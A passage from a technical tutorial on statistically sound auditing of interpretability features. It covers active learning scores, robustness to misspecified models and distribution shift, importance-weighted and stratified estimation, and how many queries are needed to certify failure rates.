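| "can i take 2 asprins at once" | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| A pasted song lyric about pills | 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.53 | 0 |

BALD gives the aspirin message and the lyric the same score because the committee disagrees equally about them. The label for the aspirin message would show whether to trust the first two members or the last two. Those pairs also disagree about amoxicillin, so the label would inform the amoxicillin prediction. The label for the lyric would separate the first and third members from the second and fourth, which makes no difference to that prediction.

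EPIG doesn't need labels from the target. Bickford Smith and colleagues note that this helps when, for example, privacy rules prevent people from reading the target inputs. An auditor with no target messages can draw x* from the pool, or resample the pool to match the expected share of each class.

The experiments used whole classifiers rather than individual features. On an artificial problem with two-dimensional inputs, a pool of 100,000 and a limit of 50 labels, BALD did much worse than random choice, while EPIG performed well despite the large pool. On three standard datasets with two kinds of model, EPIG matched or beat BALD. In the test most relevant to an auditor, a network had to tell handwritten 1s from 7s when the pool contained all ten digits. EPIG's advantage over BALD was largest there, since most of the pool had little to do with the task.

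EPIG kept most of its advantage in the handwriting tests even when x* was drawn from the pool, without any information about the target inputs. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from scoring predictions instead of parameters, and an auditor can get that part of the gain without knowing exactly what the app's messages will look like.

In *Test Distribution—Aware Active Learning*, Kirsch, Rainforth and Gal (2021) trace the idea to MacKay in 1992. They expect EPIG to do no better than BALD when the model can learn a general skill that the task depends on from inputs outside the target, as any photograph can help an image network learn to detect edges. They expect the same when the model is so well suited to the task that nearly everything it can learn is useful. They also found that EPIG could take a lot of computation to choose many inputs at once, and that a related score, which considers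 a whole set of target inputs together, did better with neural networks on handwritten digits.

EPIG still relies on the surrogate to estimate which labels would inform which predictions. If no committee member can detect misspelled drug names, they will all classify "amoxicilin dose for todler" as not about dosing, and EPIG will estimate that no label would provide information about that prediction.

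### Why a wrong model makes shift worse

Shift causes the most trouble when the assumed response curve is wrong and the auditor's queries differ from the inputs in the target. If the curve is right, shift mainly reduces precision, because data from any range of inputs can determine the parameters and the fitted curve then holds everywhere. Even a wrong curve can do little harm when the auditor tests the same inputs that the target contains, since the fit will be about as good as that family of curves allows for those inputs.

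Suppose the dosing feature misses 10% of questions for reasons unrelated to spelling, and the auditor fits a logistic curve that doesn't allow for this. The true threshold is four spelling errors and the slope parameter is 1. Following the earlier advice, the auditor tests questions with two and six errors, and the feature fires on 79% of the first group and 11% of the second. A logistic curve passes exactly through both points, so the fit doesn't reveal the problem. For questions with no errors, the curve predicts that the feature will miss 4%, but it actually misses 12%. More queries at two and six errors would make the auditor more confident in the 4% estimate without correcting it.

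Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, split the average squared error on the target into three parts. Let f* be the true response, f̄ the best curve of the assumed form for the target, and f̂ the curve that the auditor fits. With E as the average over target inputs:

E(f̂ − f*)² = E(f̄ − f*)² + E(f̂ − f̄)² + 2E[(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)]

The first term is the best curve's own error, which no choice of queries can reduce. The second measures how far the fitted curve is from the best one. If the auditor samples from the target, this distance shrinks as data accumulate. If they sample elsewhere, the fit approaches the best curve for the inputs they tested, and more data may not close the gap. The last term is positive when the two errors reinforce each other and negative when they partly cancel.

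They also prove an upper bound, building on work by Amortila and colleagues. It multiplies the largest importance weight by a sum that includes the square of the model's largest error. More queries reduce the bound's sampling error but not that product. In the two-level design above, the auditor never tests questions with no errors, so their weight is infinite and the bound gives no protection.

Adaptive rules are particularly vulnerable to differences between the test pool and the target inputs because they use the model both to interpret answers and to choose the next query. Tang and colleagues propose a rule that favors queries that are informative, resemble the target inputs and produce errors that cancel. In their experiments, it did better than rules that used only the first criterion or the first two. It needs examples of target inputs, which an auditor may not have.

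A safeguard that takes less effort is to test the curve on the target inputs. Among 100 dosing questions with no errors, the logistic curve predicts about four misses, but the auditor would see about twelve.

### Designs that allow for a wrong model

The auditor can also make the score account for possible errors in the assumed model. Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, treat the choice of query as a game. The experimenter chooses how to query, and an opponent then replaces the assumed model with the nearby one that makes the answers least informative. The game limits the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much distributions differ) between the two models, so the opponent can't simply make the answers random.

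The solution replaces expected information gain with a quantity that depends on a number α between 0 and 1. For a yes/no answer, it takes one line to compute:

EIG_α(s) = α ÷ (α − 1) × log₂ Σ_y [average over θ of p(y given θ, s)^α]^(1/α)

This score approaches the ordinary EIG as α approaches 1. For α near 1, it is roughly the EIG minus a penalty for queries whose information gain varies a lot between outcomes. As α approaches 0, the score falls to zero for every query, because an auditor who doesn't trust the model at all can't expect to learn anything with it.

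The robust score may well pick the same query. In the earlier example with possible thresholds of two, four and six errors, setting α = 0.5 lowers the score of a question with four errors from 0.32 to 0.18 bits, and the score of a question with no errors from 0.04 to 0.02 bits. The question with four errors is still by far the better choice.

The method also changes how the auditor learns from the answer. Bayes' rule becomes:

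p(θ given y) ∝ p(θ) × p(y given θ, s)^α

At α = 0.5, each answer counts for half as much as usual.

Abdulsamad and colleagues tested this in simulations where the assumed model was wrong. In a straight-line regression with more extreme noise than the model allowed for, the best design's error fell from 0.257 with the ordinary method to 0.247 with α = 0.056. In a simulated A/B test, which compares success rates in two groups, the error fell further, from 0.106 to 0.071 with α around 0.15. But with α = 0.011, a more cautious setting, it rose to 0.120, which was worse than the ordinary method. The ordinary method was also overconfident in both simulations, as its intervals contained the true value less often than they should have.

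In the A/B simulation, the robust design put all 100 participants in one group when α was 0.15 or lower, and relied on the prior for the other group. This was safe because the true rates in the simulation came from that prior. But an auditor who did the same with clean and misspelled questions might never test one of the two types.

None of these simulations used a correct model, so they don't show how much a robust design loses when the auditor's assumptions are correct. Abdulsamad and colleagues warn only that the designs may be overly conservative and that setting α from the data remains an unsolved problem. Part of the loss comes from the update rule. If each answer counts for half as much, the auditor needs about twice as many queries to become equally certain.

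Simpler precautions take fewer queries. The auditor can spread queries evenly over zero to eight errors, which can reveal a curve of the wrong shape. If the logistic curve is correct, this takes about 1.3 times as many queries as the optimal two-level design. Alternatively, the auditor can keep 80% of the queries on the optimal levels and use the rest to check other inputs. This would take at most 1.25 times as many queries, even if the checks added nothing to the fit. For most audits, either precaution is probably a better choice than a small α.

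### A procedure for the dosing audit

The auditor starts by listing the ways the app's messages could differ from the stored ones, then turns each into something they can vary on purpose. The edits and held-out datasets of David and colleagues are a good model because each tests one specific change.

| Plausible shift | Design variable | Levels to test | What a query takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| More typing errors | Number and position of errors | 0, 1, 3 and 6 errors, near the end or throughout | A forward pass |
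| Different wording | Paraphrases of known dosing questions | Original, short, indirect | A forward pass and a quick check of the meaning |
| New document types | Source of the text | Chat message, forwarded pharmacy email | A label and a forward pass |
| New topics | Kind of drug | Common, rare, brand name | A label if the pool has too few examples |

Typing errors and paraphrases don't change the request, so the auditor can reuse the labels from known dosing questions for these variants. Most of the labels set aside for testing shifted inputs should go to new document types and topics instead. The auditor should reserve those labels before the adaptive search begins, because the acquisition rule may otherwise use the whole labeling budget on one promising group and leave the emails untested.

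Testing several shifts together takes fewer runs than testing them one at a time. For example, three shifts with two levels each (no typing errors or three, original wording or paraphrase, chat or email) make eight combinations. With 25 questions per combination, the test takes 200 runs, and each level of each shift gets 100 questions. Testing each shift separately against a common baseline, with 100 questions per group, would take 400 runs and wouldn't show whether typing errors do more harm in emails than in chats.

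Inputs will shift in ways that nobody listed. To estimate how large the resulting errors could be, the auditor can leave out one kind of input at a time, predict the feature's failure rate on it from the other kinds, and compare the prediction with the measured rate. If the predictions are often wrong by ten percentage points, a new kind of input could easily produce an error that large. This works only if the kinds are truly different, because near-duplicates would predict each other well and understate the error.

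The report to the company should then state the range the tests covered. For instance, the auditor might write that the feature misses 2% of the dosing questions in the stored messages, and up to 6% if misspelled questions rise from 10% to 31% and nothing else changes. If other things change too, but χ² stays below 0.5, the miss rate could reach 12%. Both limits assume the 2% is exact, so the auditor should add its sampling error. If the pool contained no pharmacy emails and the auditor tested none, the auditor should say that the report doesn't cover them.

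## Getting unbiased figures from inputs chosen adaptively

Choosing informative messages produces a sample that doesn't resemble the pool, so the sample's averages are wrong for the pool. Suppose dosing questions make up 80% of the 1,000 messages that fire the feature and 0.5% of the 99,000 that don't. The pool then contains 800 + 495 = 1,295 dosing questions, or 1.3%. If the auditor labels 100 messages from each group, about 80 of the firing messages and perhaps one of the others will concern dosing, which is about 40% of the sample. Labeling more messages chosen in the same way would make the auditor more confident in this figure without correcting it.

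The correction weights each labelled message by the number of messages it represents, which is 1,000 ÷ 100 = 10 for a firing message and 990 for a silent one. On average, this gives 80 × 10 + 0.5 × 990 = 1,295, the true number.

### Importance weights and the best sampling probabilities

The same correction works when every message has its own probability of being drawn. Let N be the size of the pool, y(x) the label of message x (1 for dosing, 0 otherwise) and q(x) the probability that a draw picks x. After n draws, the estimated share of dosing questions is:

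estimate = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ ÷ (N × q(xᵢ))

The importance weight is 1 ÷ (N × q(x)), the probability of drawing x under random sampling divided by the actual probability of drawing it. On average, one weighted draw gives Σₓ q(x) × y(x) ÷ (N × q(x)). The q's cancel, leaving Σₓ y(x) ÷ N, the true share. This holds however badly the auditor chose q, as long as every message that could be a dosing question had some chance of being drawn. If the audit is about the phone app's messages, the auditor also multiplies each weight by the shift weight from the previous section.

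A good q reduces the variance. For any quantity h(x), one weighted draw has a variance of:

Σₓ h(x)² ÷ (N² × q(x)) − (mean of h)²

Only the sum depends on q. It is the average square of |h(x)| ÷ (N × q(x)), and an average square is never smaller than the square of the average. The two are equal when |h(x)| ÷ (N × q(x)) is the same for every message, so the best q(x) is proportional to |h(x)|. For yes/no labels, this means drawing only dosing questions, and a single draw would then give the exact answer. But this requires already knowing which messages are dosing questions, which would make the audit unnecessary.

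In practice, the auditor has the surrogate's probability p(x) that x concerns dosing. Since y² = y for a yes/no label, the expected value of y² is p(x), and the best q(x) is proportional to √p(x). Making q(x) proportional to p(x) itself is no better than random sampling, because if q(x) = p(x) ÷ (Nμ), where μ is the true share, both methods have variance μ − μ².

In the dosing audit, suppose the surrogate marks 2,000 of the silent messages as suspicious, and 20% of those (400) are dosing questions. The other 97,000 silent messages contain the remaining 95, or about 0.1%. If the auditor samples in proportion to p(x), a dosing question from the 97,000 gets a weight of 13, compared with 0.016 for one that fires the feature. The rare draws with large weights cancel the benefit of the frequent draws with small weights. Sampling in proportion to √p(x) cuts the variance about sixfold.

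### LURE, term by term

An adaptive audit breaks two assumptions behind the simple formula: the auditor never labels the same message twice, and q changes after each label. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth solved this in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021). At step m, the auditor already knows m − 1 labels and only has to estimate the rest of the pool:

estimateₘ = (1/N) × (sum of the labels so far + yₘ ÷ qₘ)

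Here qₘ is the probability with which step m picked this message from those still unlabelled. Each of these estimates is unbiased, whatever earlier labels led the auditor to choose qₘ. A plain average of them is also unbiased, but a different weighting of the steps has lower variance. This gives the *levelled unbiased risk estimator* (LURE), for M labels in total:

LURE = (1/M) Σₘ vₘyₘ

vₘ = 1 + (N − M) ÷ (N − m) × (1 ÷ ((N − m + 1) × qₘ) − 1)

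| Part of vₘ | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N − m + 1 | Number of messages still unlabelled at step m |
| 1 ÷ ((N − m + 1) × qₘ) | The importance weight: 1 for a random pick, below 1 for a favoured message, above 1 for a neglected one |
| The same, minus 1 | How far the weight is from that of a random pick |
| (N − M) ÷ (N − m) | How much of that correction to apply, given how much of the pool the auditor will label |

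With 200 labels from 100,000 messages, the last factor is almost 1, so vₘ is almost equal to the importance weight. A message picked at 20 times the random rate counts as 0.05 of a label, and one picked at a fifth of the random rate counts as 5 labels. The factor matters when the pool is small. With 200 labels from only 300 messages, it is 0.33 at the first step, so a first message picked at a fifth of the random rate counts as 2.3 labels instead of 5.

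LURE requires the auditor to draw messages at random. The acquisition rules discussed earlier always take the message with the highest score, which gives every other message a probability of zero, and weighting cannot correct for messages that had no chance of selection. The auditor can instead turn the scores into probabilities and record each one. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) also gives every input a minimum probability, because an input that was very unlikely to be drawn would otherwise get a very large weight and could dominate the estimate.

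The figures in the audit's report always need these weights, but the surrogate's training may not. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) explains that active learning tends to select difficult examples, which makes the average loss look too high, while overfitting makes it look too low. When overfitting is substantial, the two biases partly cancel, and removing only one of them doesn't improve the model.

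### Filling in the missing labels with a surrogate

The auditor can instead have the surrogate predict the missing labels. The estimated share of dosing questions is then the average of p(x) over the pool, and the auditor uses labels only to improve the surrogate. This avoids large weights, but any error in the surrogate carries over directly into the estimate. If the surrogate gives the 97,000 ordinary silent messages an average probability of 0.3% instead of 0.1%, it adds almost 200 dosing questions that don't exist.

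A compromise is to use the predictions and let a sample of labels correct them:

estimate = average of p(x) over the pool + weighted average of (y − p(x)) over the labelled messages

If the surrogate's predictions are too high, the second term is negative on average and exactly cancels the excess, so the estimate is unbiased for any surrogate. With correct predictions for the three groups (80%, 20% and 0.1%), this would cut the variance 2.2-fold even if the auditor picked the messages at random. *Scalable Model-Assisted Multi-Target Estimation in Large Image Collections* (Hamilton, Lai and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of combination to estimate many quantities at once, which would suit an auditor with hundreds of features to check.

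### Scoring explanations of vision neurons

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues applied importance weighting directly to neurons. They scored an explanation by the correlation between a neuron's activations and human labels for the concept across 50,000 images.

Correlation suits importance sampling because it is an average. It is the average of ā(x) × c̄(x), where ā(x) and c̄(x) are an image's activation and label, measured in standard deviations from their means. For a rare concept, a few images determine most of this average. If 50 of the 50,000 images contain the concept, c̄ is about 32 for those 50 and −0.03 for the rest. A random sample of 180 images has an 84% chance of containing none of the 50.

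The best sampling probability is proportional to |ā(x) × c̄(x)|. Since c̄ is unknown, they estimate it with SigLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. They draw 80% of the images this way and 20% uniformly at random, which keeps every weight at 5 or less. The weighted estimate still has some bias because it divides by a standard deviation estimated from the sample, but this bias shrinks as the sample grows.

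Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, in *Beyond Top Activations*, report that guided sampling needs about 13 times fewer images than random sampling for the same accuracy. A better way of pooling the raters' answers cuts the number of ratings per image about threefold. Together, the two changes cut the cost of scoring 1,000 neuron-explanation pairs about 40-fold, from an estimated $90,000 to $2,160. The lower figure is based on 180 images per pair and three ratings per image, at $0.004 per rating.

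An earlier version of the paper reported savings of about 30 and 5 times, and a drop in cost from $108,000 to $720. Oikarinen and colleagues based those figures on a validation study of five neurons. The later study used ten, and their estimate of the raters' error rate rose from 13% to 23%. An auditor should plan with the later figures.

The saving depends heavily on how well the guiding model recognises the concept. The supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* groups 2,048 neurons by SigLIP's AUC for detecting their concepts. For each group, it gives the average error in the correlation estimated from 180 correctly labelled images, relative to the true correlation.

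| SigLIP's AUC for the concept | Neurons | Error, random sampling | Error, guided sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 217 | 27% | 27% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 209 | 41% | 35% |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 204 | 45% | 30% |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 359 | 51% | 21% |
| Above 0.99 | 1,059 | 68% | 9% |

Even a guide whose accuracy was close to guessing did no harm on average. But these concepts were class names from ImageNet, a standard image dataset, and SigLIP could recognise most of them almost perfectly. An auditor looking for misspelled dosing questions can't count on such a good guide. Sampling in proportion to ā², which needs no guide, also beat random sampling by a wide margin, though it did worse than sampling with SigLIP.

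### Pooling the raters' answers

Majority voting works badly for rare concepts. If three raters are each wrong 23% of the time, their majority is wrong 13% of the time, and for a concept in 0.1% of images nearly every "yes" is then a mistake. Oikarinen and colleagues use Bayes' rule instead. If b is the prior probability that the concept is present, η the error rate, and k of r raters say "yes", then:

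P(present) = b(1 − η)ᵏηʳ⁻ᵏ ÷ [b(1 − η)ᵏηʳ⁻ᵏ + (1 − b)ηᵏ(1 − η)ʳ⁻ᵏ]

With b = 5%, two "yes" answers out of three give a probability of only 15%, although a majority vote would record a definite "yes". Three out of three give 66%. The formula assumes that raters make mistakes independently and equally often on every image. Letting the error rate vary between images is more realistic but did slightly worse in the validation study.

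SigLIP can also supply the prior for each image, and this hybrid gave the lowest error with a moderate number of ratings. SigLIP alone was about as accurate as the hybrid with 100 ratings per explanation, or as human ratings alone with 800. *Beyond Top Activations* therefore recommends automated scoring below 100 ratings per explanation, the hybrid between 100 and 1,000, and human ratings alone above that.

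However, a prior from a model can favour explanations that come from the same model. The study compared five ways of generating explanations, and the winner, Linear Explanations, had used SigLIP to find its explanations. For neurons in one of the two networks, its average correlation was 0.25 with the SigLIP prior and 0.10 with a uniform prior. Its lead over the runner-up for those neurons was statistically significant with the SigLIP prior (p = 0.004) but not with the uniform one (p = 0.43). Linear Explanations came first with either prior, so the ranking may be right, but the human ratings support it much less than the headline figures suggest.

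The MAIA agent did well in its own evaluation but averaged 0.11 with the SigLIP prior, about half the score of Linear Explanations. Oikarinen and colleagues think language model methods focus too much on strong activations and produce explanations that are too specific. They expect such methods to do better on SAE features, which the study did not include.

### Active testing of language models

*Active testing* uses these tools to evaluate a whole model with few labels. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) estimated the average loss of Llama 2 and Gemma 3 models on text classification. Their surrogate was either the evaluated model itself or another language model, with a few labelled examples in its prompt, and they never updated it. They drew inputs in proportion to the loss the surrogate predicted, which is high where the surrogate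 and the evaluated model disagree, and corrected the estimate with LURE.

The squared error was typically 25% to 50% lower than with random sampling, and sometimes up to 80% lower. The typical gain is therefore equivalent to 1.3 to 2 times as many random labels. This is far less than the 13 times for neuron explanations, probably because the loss is spread over many inputs, whereas a few images determine the correlation for a rare concept. A surrogate with seven billion parameters worked well for evaluating a model with 70 billion. Using such a fixed surrogate to fill in the missing labels did much worse than LURE in all but one case.

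An auditor runs an audit only once, so they must also estimate its error from that run. Berrada and colleagues estimate the squared error with a bootstrap, which resamples the M weighted losses many times with replacement, averages each resample and measures how much the averages vary. They put a 95% interval around this estimate. The intervals contained the true squared error 88% of the time, and about 94% of the time in most runs with at least 100 labels. Because these intervals are for the squared error, the 88% doesn't measure how often an interval around the loss estimate would contain the true loss.

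Wrong labels caused the one clear failure, in which the 70-billion-parameter surrogate gave worse estimates than random sampling on a dataset of film reviews. Berrada and colleagues examined the 136 reviews on which the evaluated model had a very high loss and found that 67% were mislabeled. The problem disappeared when they removed those reviews. A good surrogate predicts a low loss on a mislabeled review, so it rarely selects one. When one is selected, its large loss also gets a large weight. The smaller surrogate did not have this problem on the same task.

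### Neyman allocation

Large individual weights are also a problem when models write out their answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, tried two versions of LURE on four question-answering benchmarks, and neither beat random sampling. They attribute this to the large weights given to inputs that are easy for the surrogate but hard for the evaluated model. The scoring may also have contributed, because when answers are scored only as right or wrong, sampling in proportion to the expected loss brings no gain even with a perfect surrogate.

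Their solution is to divide the pool into groups and sample at random within each. Let W_h be group h's share of the pool, σ_h the standard deviation of the results within it, and n_h its number of labels. Weighting each group's average by W_h gives an unbiased estimate for any grouping, as long as every group gets at least one label. Its variance is:

variance = Σ_h W_h²σ_h² ÷ n_h

For a fixed total n, the variance is smallest when n_h is proportional to W_hσ_h, a rule Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. The minimum is (Σ_h W_hσ_h)² ÷ n. Larger and more variable groups get more labels. A bad surrogate groups inputs poorly, which wastes labels, but it can't give any single input an extreme weight within its group.

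Nobody knows σ_h before labelling, so Liu and colleagues estimate it using a surrogate that answers each question ten times. They sort the questions into five groups by how much the answers differ in meaning, then estimate σ_h from how often the answers agree, and add a constant so that no group gets too few labels. This method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling to reach the same accuracy. In one detailed comparison, its squared error averaged 84% of random sampling's, compared with 83% when using the true σ_h and 91% when dividing the labels in proportion to group size.

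The gains are modest because σ_h can't vary much on such benchmarks. It is 0.5 for a group in which half the answers are right, and still 0.3 when 90% are right. The gains can be much larger for rare concepts.

### Allocating 200 labels in the dosing audit

In the dosing audit, σ is 0.4 for the firing messages and 0.07 for the silent ones. Multiplying each σ by its group's share of the pool gives 0.004 and 0.070, so about 5% of the labels should go to the firing messages. If the silent messages are split into the 2,000 suspicious ones and the 97,000 others, the products are 0.004 for the firing messages, 0.008 for the suspicious ones and 0.030 for the others.

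| Design | Firing messages labelled | Silent messages labelled | Reduction in variance | Standard error of the estimated 1,295 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | About 2 | About 198 | None | 799 |
| Equal split | 100 | 100 | 1.3-fold | 699 |
| Neyman, two groups | 11 | 189 | 2.3-fold | 522 |
| Neyman, three groups | 19 | 38 suspicious, 143 others | 7.1-fold | 299 |

Most of the labels go to silent messages, as in the earlier comparison of precision and recall, even though nearly every answer for them will be "no".

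The auditor can benefit even from inaccurate guesses. If they thought 2% of the silent messages concerned dosing instead of 0.5%, the two-group design would have only 2.5% more variance than the best one. If the surrogate were useless, so that suspicious messages were no more likely to contain dosing questions than other silent ones, the three-group allocation would still cut the variance 1.9-fold.

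Recall is harder to estimate than the number of dosing questions. True recall here is 800 ÷ 1,295, or 62%. With 200 labels, the standard error of the estimate is roughly 24 percentage points in the two-group design and 14 in the three-group one. A ratio of two unbiased estimates is also slightly biased, though the bias shrinks as the number of labels grows.

The auditor can introduce another bias by changing the allocation as labels come in. Suppose they stop labelling the suspicious group if the first ten messages contain no dosing questions, and continue otherwise. An estimate of zero is then never corrected, while further labels tend to pull a high estimate back towards the true rate, so the group's estimated rate will be too low on average. Liu and colleagues avoid this by fixing the allocation before collecting any labels. Alternatively, the auditor can label in two rounds, compute a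 separate estimate from each, and combine them with weights chosen in advance. Deciding when to stop the whole audit needs similar care.

Labelling errors matter most among the 97,000 ordinary silent messages, where each label stands for 678 messages. If three crowd workers with a 23% error rate voted on each of the 143 sampled messages, they would wrongly label about 19 as dosing questions, raising the estimate for the pool by about 13,000. A careful rater should therefore check every "yes" in this group. In the validation study for the neuron explanations, three of the researchers rated some of the images and agreed with one another far more than the crowd workers did (a kappa of 0.77 compared with 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

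Even with perfect labels, there is an 87% chance that none of the 143 ordinary silent messages contains a dosing question. The estimate for that group is then zero, and its estimated standard error is also zero because a bootstrap can only resample the zeros. The true rate could still be as high as 2.1% at 95% confidence, which would mean about 2,000 more missed questions. The sevenfold reduction describes how much the estimate would vary across many repeated audits, but after a single audit the auditor would have to report a much wider range.

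## Setting the query budget for an audit

With 200 labels, the dosing audit could not rule out about 2,000 missed questions. Choosing better messages to label would reduce that uncertainty, but the auditor first has to decide what the company should be able to claim after the audit, because that claim determines most of the budget.

### What a clean result supports

Suppose the feature stays off on a share p of the inputs that should activate it. If the auditor tests n random inputs of that kind, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

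upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

To claim a failure rate under 1%, the auditor therefore needs to test 299 random inputs without a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces such bounds to papers from 1934 and 1983, and adds that demonstrating a very small failure rate takes very many trials.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the bound to tests of whole models for harmful outputs. If a model produces none in 520 prompts, its true rate could still be as high as 0.57%. A model that responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000 would produce no harmful responses on a 313-prompt benchmark 73% of the time.

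A budget of 299 inputs also allows no failures, so an acceptable feature can fail the audit by chance. The calculations in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) imply that a feature with an acceptable true failure rate of 0.5% would pass only about 22% of the time. An auditor who expects a rate near 0.5% could instead plan for about 1,940 inputs and accept up to 12 failures, which raises the chance of passing to 82%. If the true rate is 0.1%, 299 inputs are enough 74% of the time.

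The source of the inputs can matter even more. To claim that the feature misses under 1% of dosing questions, the auditor needs 299 dosing questions picked without regard to the feature. Only 1.3% of the stored messages are dosing questions, so the auditor would have to label about 23,000 random messages to find that many. If users in the phone app trial chose a topic for each message, and 90% of the messages filed under "medicines" were dosing questions, about 332 labels would be enough. But the claim would cover only the dosing questions filed there, which may be easier to recognise than the rest.

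### Claims about many features

If the auditor tests 1,000 features on 299 inputs each, 95% confidence in each claim doesn't amount to 95% confidence in all of them. Even if every feature failed on exactly 1% of inputs, about 50 would get a clean result by luck. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the features. For m features and a limit ε on the failure rate, it gives:

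queries per feature ≈ (3 + ln m) ÷ ε

The exact figure for 1,000 features and a 1% limit is about 985. The correction is still valid when the features' failures are related, for example because the auditor tests them all on the same texts.

| Claim, if the auditor sees no failures | Queries per feature | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The average failure rate over 1,000 features is under 1% | A random feature for each query | 299 |
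| One feature, named in advance, fails under 1% of the time | 299 | 299 |
| Each of 1,000 features fails under 1% of the time, taken singly | 299 | 299,000 |
| All 1,000 features fail under 1% of the time, taken jointly | 985 | 985,000 |

The totals assume that each feature needs its own inputs, as in the sensitivity tests of Tian and colleagues. The claim about the average takes few queries because it can hold even if some features fail badly. If ten of the 1,000 features never fired and the rest were perfect, the average failure rate would be 1%.

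These bounds don't apply to an adaptive search that finds no failures, because they assume that every query has the same probability p of exposing one. An acquisition rule changes that probability, and reduces it to zero if the surrogate doesn't capture the kind of input that causes failures.

The search finds failures sooner. Labeling 30 of the silent messages that the surrogate marked as suspicious would uncover at least one missed dosing question 99.9% of the time, compared with 14% for 30 silent messages chosen at random. But a search confined to the suspicious group would never find the 95 missed questions outside it.

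Many audits need both a search and a random sample. Searching first makes sense because the company may want to replace a bad feature before paying for the random sample. If the acquisition rule draws a fifth of its inputs uniformly at random, those draws alone support a bound of 15 ÷ n, where n is the total number of draws.

### Screening first, then testing the suspects

An auditor with many features to test can use few queries on most of them. Suppose they test 1,000 features on 60 inputs each, then test the 50 that failed most often on 1,000 more inputs each. This takes 60,000 + 50,000 = 110,000 queries, compared with 300,000 for testing every feature on 300 inputs.

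| | 300 inputs for every feature | 60 inputs, then 1,000 for the worst 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Total queries | 300,000 | 110,000 |
| Chance that a feature with a 5% failure rate shows no failures at first | Almost zero | 5% |
| The same for a 1% failure rate | 5% | 55% |
| Upper bound for a clean feature, taken singly | 1% | 4.9% after the screen, 0.3% after the second stage |
| Upper bound for clean features, taken jointly | 3.2% | 15% after the screen, 1% after the second stage |

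The two-stage plan is good for finding features that fail often, but it supports only weak claims about the 950 features that never reach the second stage. It will also miss more than half of the features with a 1% failure rate.

Even the 5% figure assumes that every feature that fails during the screen advances to the second stage. If 950 of the features fail on 0.1% of inputs, about 55 of them will fail at least once during the screen, which is enough to fill all 50 places. A feature with a 5% failure rate fails exactly once in 60 inputs about 15% of the time, and might then be left out of the second stage. The auditor should reserve some queries in case the shortlist is longer than planned.

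The auditor should report only the second-stage results for the shortlisted features. Some of these features made the list by chance, so the failure rates measured in the screen will be too high on average.

Shortlisting features by how much the model's predictions suffer when each one is removed can select artefacts of a particular training run. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that about 47 of the 50 most important SAE features in GPT-2 had no match in an SAE trained from a different random starting point, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. The problem comes from a single direction that accounts for most of the variation in the activations, and it did not appear in two Gemma models where that direction was less dominant. An auditor who wants to learn how the model works should care whether a feature would reappear in another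 SAE, though a company that uses one particular SAE may not.

*Multi-armed bandit* methods allocate queries more flexibly by repeatedly choosing which of several options, here features, to test next based on the results so far. After each batch of queries, the auditor updates an interval for each feature's failure rate, drops any feature whose interval lies entirely above or below 1%, and divides the next batch among the rest.

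Adaptive sampling saves many queries on bad features but almost none on good ones. A feature that fails on 20% of inputs will be clearly above the failure-rate limit within a few dozen queries, while one that never fails still needs about 300 to get below it. If nearly all the features are good, I wouldn't expect a bandit method to greatly reduce the number of queries needed for certification. It is more useful for finding the ten worst features, because the auditor can stop testing a feature as soon as it is clearly not one of them.

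Bandit methods can also combine automated scores with occasional human checks, which correct the scores just as labels correct a surrogate's predictions. In *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026), the margin of error for this correction is inversely proportional to the lowest probability of a check. Reducing that probability from 10% to 5% therefore doubles the margin for the same number of scored items.

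### Stopping early without fooling yourself

If the dosing feature fails once in the first 299 inputs, the auditor could extend the test, since one failure in 473 inputs also gives an upper bound of 1%, as do two failures in 628. Each of these tests is valid if the auditor picks it in advance. But an auditor who starts with the first test and moves on to the next whenever the feature doesn't pass will pass a feature with a true failure rate of 1% about 9.3% of the time, not 5%. More extensions would raise this further.

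*CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing policies trained by reinforcement learning, recommends adding samples only while certification still looks feasible. Stopping early on a hopeless case is harmless because it certifies nothing. However, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that ordinary confidence intervals hold only for a sample size fixed in advance, so adding samples to a promising case invalidates them.

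Agents that explain features also stop when the results look good. DAFI, for example, stops once its explanation meets every criterion, and otherwise keeps the best of up to ten rounds. One criterion is that at least 80% of the texts that fit the explanation activate the feature. Suppose the true share is 60% and each round tests ten new texts. Even if the explanation never improved, it would meet this criterion 17% of the time in a single round and 84% of the time in at least one of ten rounds. Liu and colleagues report that 145 of 250 features took no more than two rounds and only eight reached the limit, so repeated testing probably affects their averages much less than this example suggests. An auditor should still test the final explanation on new texts.

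A *confidence sequence* removes the need to fix the sample size. It is a series of intervals, one for each n, that all contain the true value at once with a probability of at least 95%. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple version for evaluations of causal claims about a model's internals, where researchers often look at the results after 100, 500 and 1,000 interventions. After n results between 0 and 1, the interval is the average so far, plus or minus:

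bₙ = √(ln(2 ÷ δₙ) ÷ 2n), where δₙ = 6δ ÷ (π²n²)

Here δ is the total permitted chance of error, such as 5%, and δₙ is the part of it assigned to sample size n. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, the parts add up to δ.

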